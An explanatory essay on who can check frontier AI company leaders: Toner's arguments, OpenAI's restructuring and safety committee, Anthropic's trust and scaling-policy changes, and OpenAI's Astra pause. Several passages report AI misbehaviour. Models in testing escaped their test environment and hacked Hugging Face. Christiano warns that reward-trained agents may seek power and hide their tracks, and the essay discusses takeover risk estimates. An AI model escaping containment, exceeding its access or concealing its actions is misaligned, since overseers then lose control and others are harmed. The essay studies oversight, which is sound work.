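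By September 2025, Toner was putting transparency first. In an Axios interview, *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"*, she said that many people in a divided field could agree on wanting more visibility into the leading companies. She said Congress could start without a new law by inviting executives to testify about what they were developing, how they tested it and what the tests had found.

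### Adaptation buffers

Toner does not think every danger from AI depends on what a few companies decide. Her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* examines the risk that terrorists or criminals will use AI to hack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed keeping dangerous models from such people by tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain a model's trained parameters, and building safeguards into the models. Toner thinks this can work for a while but not indefinitely.

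Her reason is that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but once a model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it drops fast. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

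Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can see that a dangerous AI ability is coming and when that ability is widely available. Society can use this time to prepare. For cyberattacks, that might mean helping water and power companies rework their security, and for biological weapons, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these as sketches. Better forecasting makes the buffer start earlier, and a modest delay before powerful models become freely available makes it end later. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens.

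Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling which systems people build gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that society should also work on reducing the harm from the systems that do spread.

Adaptation makes a single chief executive less important in protecting against misuse, because state governments, hospitals and start-ups can all do part of the work. But they have to know what is coming, and the company that trains the model knows first. Suppose an ability will be cheap enough for anyone to use two years after a company first achieves it. If the company uses the model internally for eighteen months before telling anyone, everyone else has six months to prepare instead of two years. Toner's transparency requirements, which cover internal use, would therefore help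 others use the buffers to prepare.

She also says that none of this deals with loss of control. She writes that people have long experience of new tools reaching bad actors but none of machines more capable than themselves, and she is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would help with such machines. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several threats arrive together within a few years.

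### The argument step by step

Toner has not set out her case as a formal argument, but its parts fit together roughly like this:

1. Leaders of frontier companies are under heavy pressure to move fast, so even well-meaning ones will sometimes go ahead when they should wait.
2. Outsiders, and often the company's own directors, cannot see what the leaders see, so they cannot tell when this is happening.
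3. Some of the resulting errors may be irreversible.
4. A body outside the company, with its own information and the power to act on it, would catch many of these errors without causing worse ones.

If all four are true, then a plan that leaves the leaders to check themselves is a bad plan.

The first step has good support from people who have worked at the companies. William Saunders, who testified at the same hearing as Toner, said he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they would make responsible decisions about AGI". TechTarget reported that he also said the incentive to deploy quickly affects the entire industry. His account deserves the same caution as those of other people who quit over safety, but the companies' need for money and their competition for staff are not in dispute.

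Toner's own position illustrates the second step. In 2025, when she was CSET's director of strategy, she said on a podcast that as a former board member she still had confidentiality obligations that do not bind former employees. So one of the few outsiders who had seen inside a frontier company could not speak freely about it. She also told Axios that the companies' policy teams often describe the technology differently than their engineers do. If that is right, a senator who asks the policy team may be worse informed than one who knows somebody in the lab.

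The third step is uncertain, and much of the argument's urgency comes from it. The fourth step has the least direct evidence, and most of the serious objections are to that step. Toner relies mainly on examples from other industries, where independent audits and certification are normal. No country has yet run this kind of oversight long enough to show that it works on frontier AI.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

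The hypothetical chief executive who gets each of ten dangerous decisions right 95% of the time illustrates steps three and four. If the executive's error rate is *e* and a check catches a share *c* of the errors before they do damage, the chance of getting all ten decisions right is (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))¹⁰, assuming the decisions are independent.

| Check on the leader | Errors caught | Errors left per decision | All ten right |
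|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | about 60% |
| One body that relies on the leader's information | 20% | 4% | about 66% |
| Five bodies that all rely on the leader's information and miss the same errors | 20% | 4% | about 66% |
| One body that spots 80% of errors but can stop only half of those | 40% | 3% | about 74% |
| One body with its own information and the power to act | 80% | 1% | about 90% |

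Adding four more committees that read the same report from the chief executive achieves nothing here. Five weak checks that missed different errors would still raise the chance only to about 85%, less than a single strong check would. A check also needs the power to act on what it finds. OpenAI's board in 2023 spotted what it considered a serious problem but could not sustain its decision, which puts it somewhere near the fourth row.

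The last column is the right measure only if a single error is irreversible, since a company that can repair its mistakes could tolerate one in twenty. The table also omits the harm of blocking good decisions, which could be large if doing so delays a useful medicine or keeps a better security tool from people who need it.

To be independent, directors need their own information, but they also need to be able to oppose the company without endangering their careers. Toner told 80,000 Hours that she was the only director with strong professional roots outside the West Coast. She thought this contributed a lot to the board's ability to dismiss Altman, because nobody could destroy her career by ruining her reputation in Silicon Valley. She described a "cult of the founder" there, in which the board's job is to stand behind the chief executive and cheer.

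Auditors face a similar problem when they earn fees from the companies they audit. In August, Fortune (2026) published a proposal for independent verification of frontier models, modelled on financial audits, which would also give insurers a basis for pricing catastrophic risk. According to the proposal, the companies have most of the expertise, although outside organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have much of it too. Financial audits are an encouraging precedent, but Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company. A licensing authority of the kind Toner proposed could revoke an auditor's licence for such conduct, but it would do less to remove the incentive those fees create.

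### Character, and who checks the checkers

One possible objection is that a leader's character still matters, most of all where the rules are out of date. Toner's own testimony supports this objection. If nobody knows how to measure the risk, nobody can write a rule that covers the important cases, and much will be left to the judgement of whoever is in charge. An unscrupulous leader can comply with every disclosure rule and still tell the regulator very little, withholding bad news that a scrupulous one would volunteer.

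This is true, and it is a good reason to care who runs OpenAI, but not to rely on that person, because character is hard to assess, even for close colleagues. People who worked closely with Altman for years disagreed about whether he was honest. Even an honest leader may not know what is happening in the company. In May 2024 a former safety researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up his equity in OpenAI so that its exit agreement would not bind him. Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that "I did not know this was happening and I should have", as Fortune (2024) reported. If he was telling the truth, he had missed an important fact about how his company treated departing staff.

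Mira Murati, who testified in 2026 that Altman had been inconsistent, also argued in June that AI has too few structural checks, at her first public appearance in 18 months (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). Her argument applies to her too, since she now runs an AI company, Thinking Machines.

A harder problem is that governments concentrate power too. An AI regulator could be wrong, partisan or uninterested, and its decisions would have the force of law. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi raises this concern about the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would leave enforcement to a single under secretary of commerce. If that official did not want to enforce the law, nobody else could, because the bill would also permanently stop the states from doing so. Safety would still depend on one person, a government official instead of a chief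 executive.

Toner has some sympathy with this worry. She rejects indefinite nonproliferation partly because enforcing it would require ever more invasive surveillance. The best reply is that her list divides oversight among many parties. Auditors, courts, whistleblowers, congressional committees and agency scientists have different sources of information and different bosses, so a mistake has to get past several of them. The power to block a release also does not give an official the ability to build or release a model. In April 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie made the corresponding point about companies, arguing that private firms should not have unilateral control over AI that affects security and safety (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Still, the reply works only for laws that actually divide power, and the details of a bill can easily undo that division.

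Another objection is that the board that fired Altman was a small group too, and its handling of the firing casts doubt on whether other small groups of outsiders would do better. Michael Wade and David Bach, who were milder than many critics, wrote within days that the affair had "an air of desperate amateurishness" and quoted the phrase "embarrassingly inept" from social media (Wade and Bach 2023).

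When 80,000 Hours put the charge of naivety to Toner in 2025, she said the directors had considered almost everything people say the board should have done and had good reasons not to do it. She stood by the big decisions, but said she would probably never be able to explain the matter fully to outsiders. She may be right, but people would have to trust her judgement on evidence they cannot see, which she says they should not have to do with a chief executive.

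Her general argument supports a better answer than the one she gave. It relies on different groups being able to correct one another, rather than on any small group being wise. On that view, the directors needed a check as much as Altman did, and the staff revolt was a rough one. A properly designed system would have made them show their evidence to an independent reviewer *before* the revolt, who might have told them either that their case was too weak or that they should publish it.

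### Rules that suit the companies

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and a leading critic of the industry, thinks the call for new rules helps the companies. She distrusts AI chief executives at least as much as Toner does. But she considers the warnings about human extinction overblown, and says they help the companies sell faulty, unreliable systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". On 1 October 2026, she described the situation as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that the companies lobby for self-policing to avoid liability under existing laws. Two days before Gebru's remarks, executives from several of the companies had stood beside President Trump to sign voluntary safety standards.

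Toner and McCauley conceded in 2024 that badly designed laws could burden smaller firms. They told policymakers to act independently of the leading companies when writing rules, and to watch for "regulatory 'moats' that shield early movers from competition". An example of industry involvement at the time was the Department of Homeland Security's new AI safety board, whose 22 members included Altman and the chief executives of Nvidia and Google's parent company, as Business Insider noted.

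The evidence on what the industry wants is mixed. In 2024 Taylor and Summers wrote that Altman had "implored" lawmakers to regulate AI, though he had also said he was "super nervous about regulatory overreach". Leading the Future, an industry-backed super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), has since spent tens of millions of dollars and has campaigned against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Greg Brockman and his wife promised it $50 million. He is withdrawing that support after a backlash, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

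The spending against candidates who offer tough rules fits Gebru's charge quite well if capture means getting weak rules, or rules that the companies enforce on themselves. A company that wanted tough rules to keep out competitors would be unlikely to spend its money this way.

Toner and Gebru both reject self-policing and want companies to be liable for the harm they cause, but they disagree about whether liability is enough. It might be enough for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because the victim sues, the company pays, and the company then makes the next version safer. Liability does much less to prevent an error that leaves nobody alive to sue, or one that costs more than the company is worth. Someone who thinks such errors are fantasy can reasonably rely on liability alone, as Gebru does, but anyone who gives them even a modest probability needs a check that operates beforehand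 and a way to keep the companies from writing it. Toner's proposal to hire more technical experts into government would help with this, because an agency that understands the models depends less on the companies to explain them.

### What the chief executives say about trusting them

Altman and Amodei have both said publicly that people should not have to rely on them. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, Altman said that no one person should be trusted with this technology and cited the board's power over him as a safeguard: "The board can fire me. I think that's important." That safeguard failed five months later. At the 2026 trial, Altman vouched for his own honesty. He may have been right, but by his own earlier standard, his honesty should not have been what mattered most.

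Amodei told CBS's 60 Minutes in November 2025 that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. Asked who had elected him and Altman, he said, "No one. Honestly, no one," and gave this as a reason for regulation. He deserves credit for admitting that nobody can overrule him, but the admission does not give anyone the means to do so.

The journalist Kate Aronoff thinks the public hears far too much about technology executives' opinions and moral character. In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, written during a run of Altman interviews in the autumn of 2026, Aronoff (2026) argues that it suits executives when people discuss these things instead of regulating their companies. While people argue about whether Altman is sincere, few people ask what his company would have to disclose, and to whom.

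She has a point, and Toner's remark to The Verge supports it. But the questions about Altman's character have been more than a distraction. The sworn testimony about what he told his directors is some of the best public evidence that a chief executive can withhold information from his board, and senators who want to require disclosure from AI companies would have a weaker case without it.

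## Who can overrule a chief executive since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's directors can still dismiss Sam Altman, as they did in 2023, but the structure around them changed in October 2025, when the company completed a restructuring that two state attorneys general had spent about a year reviewing. At some other frontier companies, nobody can overrule the person in charge.

### The plan OpenAI dropped

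OpenAI's original proposal would have ended the charity's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. After she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI announced a new plan in 2025 that left the charity in control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, acknowledged that the plan had changed in discussion with the two states.

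OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of it. Investors' profits are no longer capped. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by the campaigners who had opposed the restructuring. The stake could fund a lot of charitable work, but it also gives the Foundation its own financial reason to avoid delaying a launch.

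The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake. It holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint every director of the company and remove them. It must also approve any change to the company's mission and any new shares that carry a vote on directors. The California Department of Justice (2025) set out these rights in a signed agreement with OpenAI, and Delaware's conditions largely match it. The main conditions are:

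- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh investors' interests at all.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
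- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a weakening of its right to appoint directors.
- The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter.

The first condition is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors can trade safety against profit as long as they consider both. How much it restrains OpenAI depends on what counts as a safety question, and the company has not published its interpretation. Delaying a launch for more tests presumably counts. OpenAI could treat the amount of computing power it gives to safety research as an ordinary budget decision, though that may matter more than a delayed launch.

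The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit," Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025). But the agreement gives California notice of big changes, not a veto over them, and it lets the Foundation's board give up the special stock in the future. In their *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the campaigners at Not For Private Gain judged the outcome much better than the first plan but still contrary to the charity's mission.

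### Two boards, nearly the same people

On paper, OpenAI's chief executive now answers to two boards. The company's board can dismiss him, and if it wrongly refuses, the Foundation's board can replace the directors who refused.

In practice the two boards are almost the same group. When Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026, every Foundation director except one also sat on the company's board. Altman is on both, and Taylor chairs both. If the company's directors wrongly backed Altman, only those same people and one other person could replace them, so the second board adds very little protection against such a mistake.

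David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, also have business ties to OpenAI, which profiles the companies they run as customers on its website. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training to remind them that their duty is to the mission, but one of the trainers is the company's own chief compliance officer.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 firing was arguably an attempt to do so, though it failed. Better evidence against his claim, concerning the committee, came out seven months after he spoke.

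### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

Both attorneys general confirmed that the committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The California agreement also calls for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026.

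The committee has used this power. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay" and that its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that an internal check at a frontier company has any effect, and it is more than OpenAI's critics expected. It would be stronger if Kolter had said which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether Altman had wanted to go ahead. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked management to give up much.

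The power to stop a release also applies only late in a model's development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A veto over releases would not have prevented this, because the models had not been released. The committee oversees "development and deployment", and its right to demand safety measures may well extend to training and internal use. The contract would presumably show whether it does, but OpenAI has not published it.

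It is also unclear whether the committee knew there was anything to stop, since outsiders have not learned whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes from test environments. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive whatever its directors receive, a right that Fortune (2025) also reported. But that helps only when the directors know what is going on. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the charity a "grantmaking organization".

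This is close to the problem the directors had in 2023, when they had no investigators and relied on what two executives gave them. The difference is that the Foundation can now demand staff and access, and its own board has the last word on how much is reasonable. If the committee still has no staff, the likeliest explanation is that the Foundation has not asked for any. (The committee does have at least one other source, since researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 wrote to it.)

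In late 2025 the committee's members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, the retired general and former National Security Agency head Paul Nakasone, and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo was still on the board. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes the committee's formal power as enormous. Whitmer doubted that four volunteer directors would have the "intestinal fortitude" to use it against the company and investors like Microsoft. Kolter's testimony partly answers that doubt. A harder problem is that the Foundation's board granted the committee its authority in a September 2024 resolution and could presumably narrow it, as long as it warned California first. Most of that board's members also run the company.

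### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano joined the committee as its fifth member in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. If the other four members still serve, two of the five are now independent of the company's board.

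Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's wording of the condition that a second director stay off the company's board, which fell due in late October. But California's agreement requires one "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. Read strictly, the clause required someone already on both boards to leave the company's. Suing over this would be pedantic, since an outsider probably serves the purpose better.

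Christiano joined in the hope of reducing the risk of losing control of AI. In his statement, he wrote that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than theoretical. He added that by joining he neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the rest of the committee took the problem.

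He judges AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. By that test, his appointment proves little so far, and the committee does not do very well either. The public knows about the committee's two formal delays because Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Kolter had to testify.

Christiano has kept his government job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will recuse himself from all CAISI matters that concern OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is the right precaution, but it means the government can no longer use one of its most experienced people for the work he knows best.

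The press has attributed several risk estimates to Christiano, and they do not all measure the same thing. In September he put the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said the numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model. He next spoke about the risk at length in Toronto, at the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, from 9 to 11 November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the opening lecture most fully. Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and that if development went as fast as possible it would be "something like a coin flip" over that period.

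The 10% figure for the next year comes from a podcast interview published on 16 November, not from the lectures. Christiano told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that "we are looking more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that the risk would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. The "maybe 20 percent" that Wilkins attributes to him is the least reliable of these numbers. It covers a wider range of harms, so it could be consistent with the 10%, but it matches nothing in the quotations from the opening lecture or in what he told Patel about takeover risk.

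The claim that made headlines was that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, compares it with heart disease and cancer. Each of those causes roughly a fifth to a quarter of deaths in rich countries, so the claim could be true even if the probability of an AI catastrophe were well below 50%.

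His one-year estimate appears to have more than doubled in about two months, though "loss of control" and "takeover" may not be quite the same event. Between the two estimates, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Constantin gives this as one reason he changed his view.

He also told Patel that "our risk assessment and governance" were probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and to respond properly. That matters more than any of these numbers for the question of who can overrule a chief executive. He was speaking as a private citizen about the field as a whole, but he sits on the committee responsible for noticing such problems.

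### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, separates its overseers from its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it gave the trustees a special class of stock that let them elect and remove some of the directors, starting with one of five and rising to a majority within four years. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

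The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei or stop a release itself. The directors it elects could do either once they are a majority, even if Amodei and his sister Daniela, who are both founders and directors, objected. This takes longer than a veto, and it works only if the trustees choose directors who will stand up to the founders and replace any who won't. Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's board, however, the trustees would not have to judge decisions they had made themselves as directors.

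Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's trust can have its powers changed or abolished without its trustees' consent if a large enough majority of the company's stockholders agrees. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental design, which is reasonable, since nobody knew whether the trust would work. But the announcement did not say how large the majority had to be. If a few large holders together had enough votes, the trust could oppose the founders only as long as those investors tolerated it.

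Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. A sale need not affect the trust's special stock, but it would change who the other stockholders are. Thousands of scattered shareholders would be harder to organise against the trust than a handful of venture funds, though that protection would mostly disappear if the founders and early investors kept shares with extra votes. A listed company also has to publish its charter, so anyone could read the rules for changing the trust.

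If Anthropic went public, any decision by the trust's directors could also move its share price. In 2023, Altman's firing put at risk a share sale that OpenAI's staff were waiting for. After a listing, Anthropic employees' savings could lose value within minutes of a dismissal or a cancelled release. The same could happen at OpenAI, which reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's appointment rights and the committee's contract would survive a listing.

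### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies have no comparable body. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has a boss who can overrule him at any time. That makes him easier to check than Altman or Amodei, but his boss answers to Alphabet's shareholders and has no special duty to safety. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta by himself, so he could replace the board if it voted to dismiss him. Elon Musk controls xAI through his rocket company SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026.

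The table leaves out regulators and courts, except where they can act against the overseers themselves.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Where the overseers get their information | Who can remove the overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace | Management, or the Safety and Security Committee | Mostly the company; the committee's chair may attend its board meetings | The Foundation's board chooses its own members; the attorneys general can sue |
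| Anthropic | The company's board, with the trust electing up to a majority | Management or the board; the trust has no direct veto | Mostly the company | Trustees choose their successors; a large majority of stockholders can change the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | DeepMind's or Alphabet's management | The company | Page and Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | The board in law, but Zuckerberg can replace the board | Zuckerberg and his managers | The company | Zuckerberg |
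| xAI | In practice, only Musk | Musk and his managers | The company | Musk |

The fourth column is nearly the same in every row. OpenAI and Anthropic have put a lot of legal work into who appoints the overseers, and much less into helping those overseers find things out for themselves. An overseer at either company who wanted to know whether a model was dangerous would mostly have to ask the people who built it.

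### Whether anyone has used these powers since 2023

No board, trust or committee at any of the five companies is publicly known to have dismissed its chief executive since OpenAI's directors tried to remove Altman in November 2023. Kolter's two delays are the closest an internal body has come to overruling a chief executive, but Altman may simply have agreed to them in conversation. Anthropic's trust has used its power to elect directors, but there is no public sign that those directors have overruled Amodei.

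In the clearest case of someone making a frontier company's leaders give up something they wanted, two elected state officials stopped OpenAI's management from ending the charity's control of the company. The charity's own board had not stopped the proposal. The officials used legal authority over charities that has nothing to do with AI. They had their own lawyers and financial advisers, and OpenAI could not offer their staff shares or threaten to hire them away. They also had a year, because a corporate restructuring can wait for a review, while a decision about a model already running inside the company may not be able to.

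It is also uncertain whether OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive today without having to reinstate him. The agreements with the attorneys general protect the Foundation's right to appoint and remove directors, but they do not prevent employees from threatening to resign, as about 95% of them did in 2023.

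## The companies' voluntary safety promises, 2023 to 2026

A board that can stop a model still has to decide when to do it. Since 2023 the frontier companies have tried to settle part of that question in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which no law required at first. In its framework, each company lists the abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them.

### How a safety framework works

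A framework starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. The company then needs a test for whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further, for instance filters on dangerous questions or better protection against theft of the model. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the model reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

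*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier companies to coordinate around such tests, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

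Toner's claim depends on who makes the decisions, and under these frameworks it is normally the company. It writes the threshold, runs the test, chooses the safeguards and judges the result, so a mistaken chief executive could influence all four. If he can also get the text rewritten, the framework restrains him only as long as he wants it to. It may still help a well-meaning leader, who will find it easier to delay a launch if he has already publicly promised to do so, and employees can hold him to it.

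### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the feedback loop that worries Christiano, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic thinks this may start to become a problem at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). At that pace, the company would make a year's worth of progress in six months.

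Testing a model cannot measure how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. The company has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI, which nobody observed, and compare that with its current pace. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two.

Anthropic was less sure in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public report with the internal version, which Anthropic showed to the outside evaluator METR. In the internal version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. At that rate, a year's worth of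 progress takes about three days longer than at exactly 2. The public wording was accurate on that indicator, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2.

In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold". Crossing that threshold would not mean that a disaster was near. But Anthropic was judging itself in a close case, and it chose the answer that raised fewer awkward questions.

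Under the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Dario Amodei and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made these decisions. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying a model based on one. They also proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting the trust. Amodei therefore could not change the policy alone, but he needed only the approval of a board on which he sat.

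Anthropic has changed the policy several times since then. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes the company had made since the previous report, including new governance and review arrangements for the reports and an updated threshold for automated research. The new threshold may be clearer or stricter than the old one, but Anthropic was still measuring its models against a threshold it had recently changed.

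### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI's framework led to a pause in August 2026. Under the April 2025 version, a model is rated "Critical", the top rating for cybersecurity, if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

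On 7 August, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, after internal tests showed significant progress in cybersecurity and unsupervised coding, according to the newsletter X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI rated the model Critical. Eleven days later, it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's next issue. Zvi Mowshowitz noted at the time in *AI #181* that Astra was still on track for a wide release, and OpenAI launched it in September.

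The pause is better evidence for safety frameworks than any promise, because a company in a close race stopped some of its most valuable work after a model did too well on a test. But the framework's April 2025 text called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI paused only parts of the work. Whether that was enough depends on what work continued, and OpenAI judged that itself. It is also hard to know how much credit the framework deserves, because OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier and the company might have slowed down without a framework.

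### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin described the change as abandoning "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's long public reply.

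Amodei defended the new version as necessary flexibility. His defence rests on a strategy he has long called the "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that careful development is possible. He said this works far better if the company is at the frontier. If he is right, a company that stops alone loses its influence and leaves the field to rivals who may take less care. Anthropic had put this more bluntly after the White House accords in September, saying "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that episode better.

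This argument has some merit. If a less careful rival is three months behind, a company that pauses alone for a year gives the world about three more months before the rival takes the lead. But the same argument would justify continuing at almost any level of danger, as long as such a rival was close behind. Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026 its models were much more capable and keeping the promise was much more likely to require a sacrifice, but a commitment to stop is useful only when the company would rather continue.

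Calvin also objected to a second document, Anthropic's frontier compliance framework. It is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and, he said, has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Anthropic wrote it to comply with California's law on frontier models, which requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Putting the more ambitious promises in a separate document may therefore keep them voluntary. Amodei again gave flexibility as his defence.

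Amodei answered the general charge by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at commercial cost: supporting California's law when AI regulation was unpopular, filtering requests about biology very aggressively, and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The list is decent evidence that Amodei means well. A binding promise would have been worth more to people who are unsure of his intentions or who wonder who will run Anthropic after him.

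On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signatories complain that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. That month, the technology news site The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

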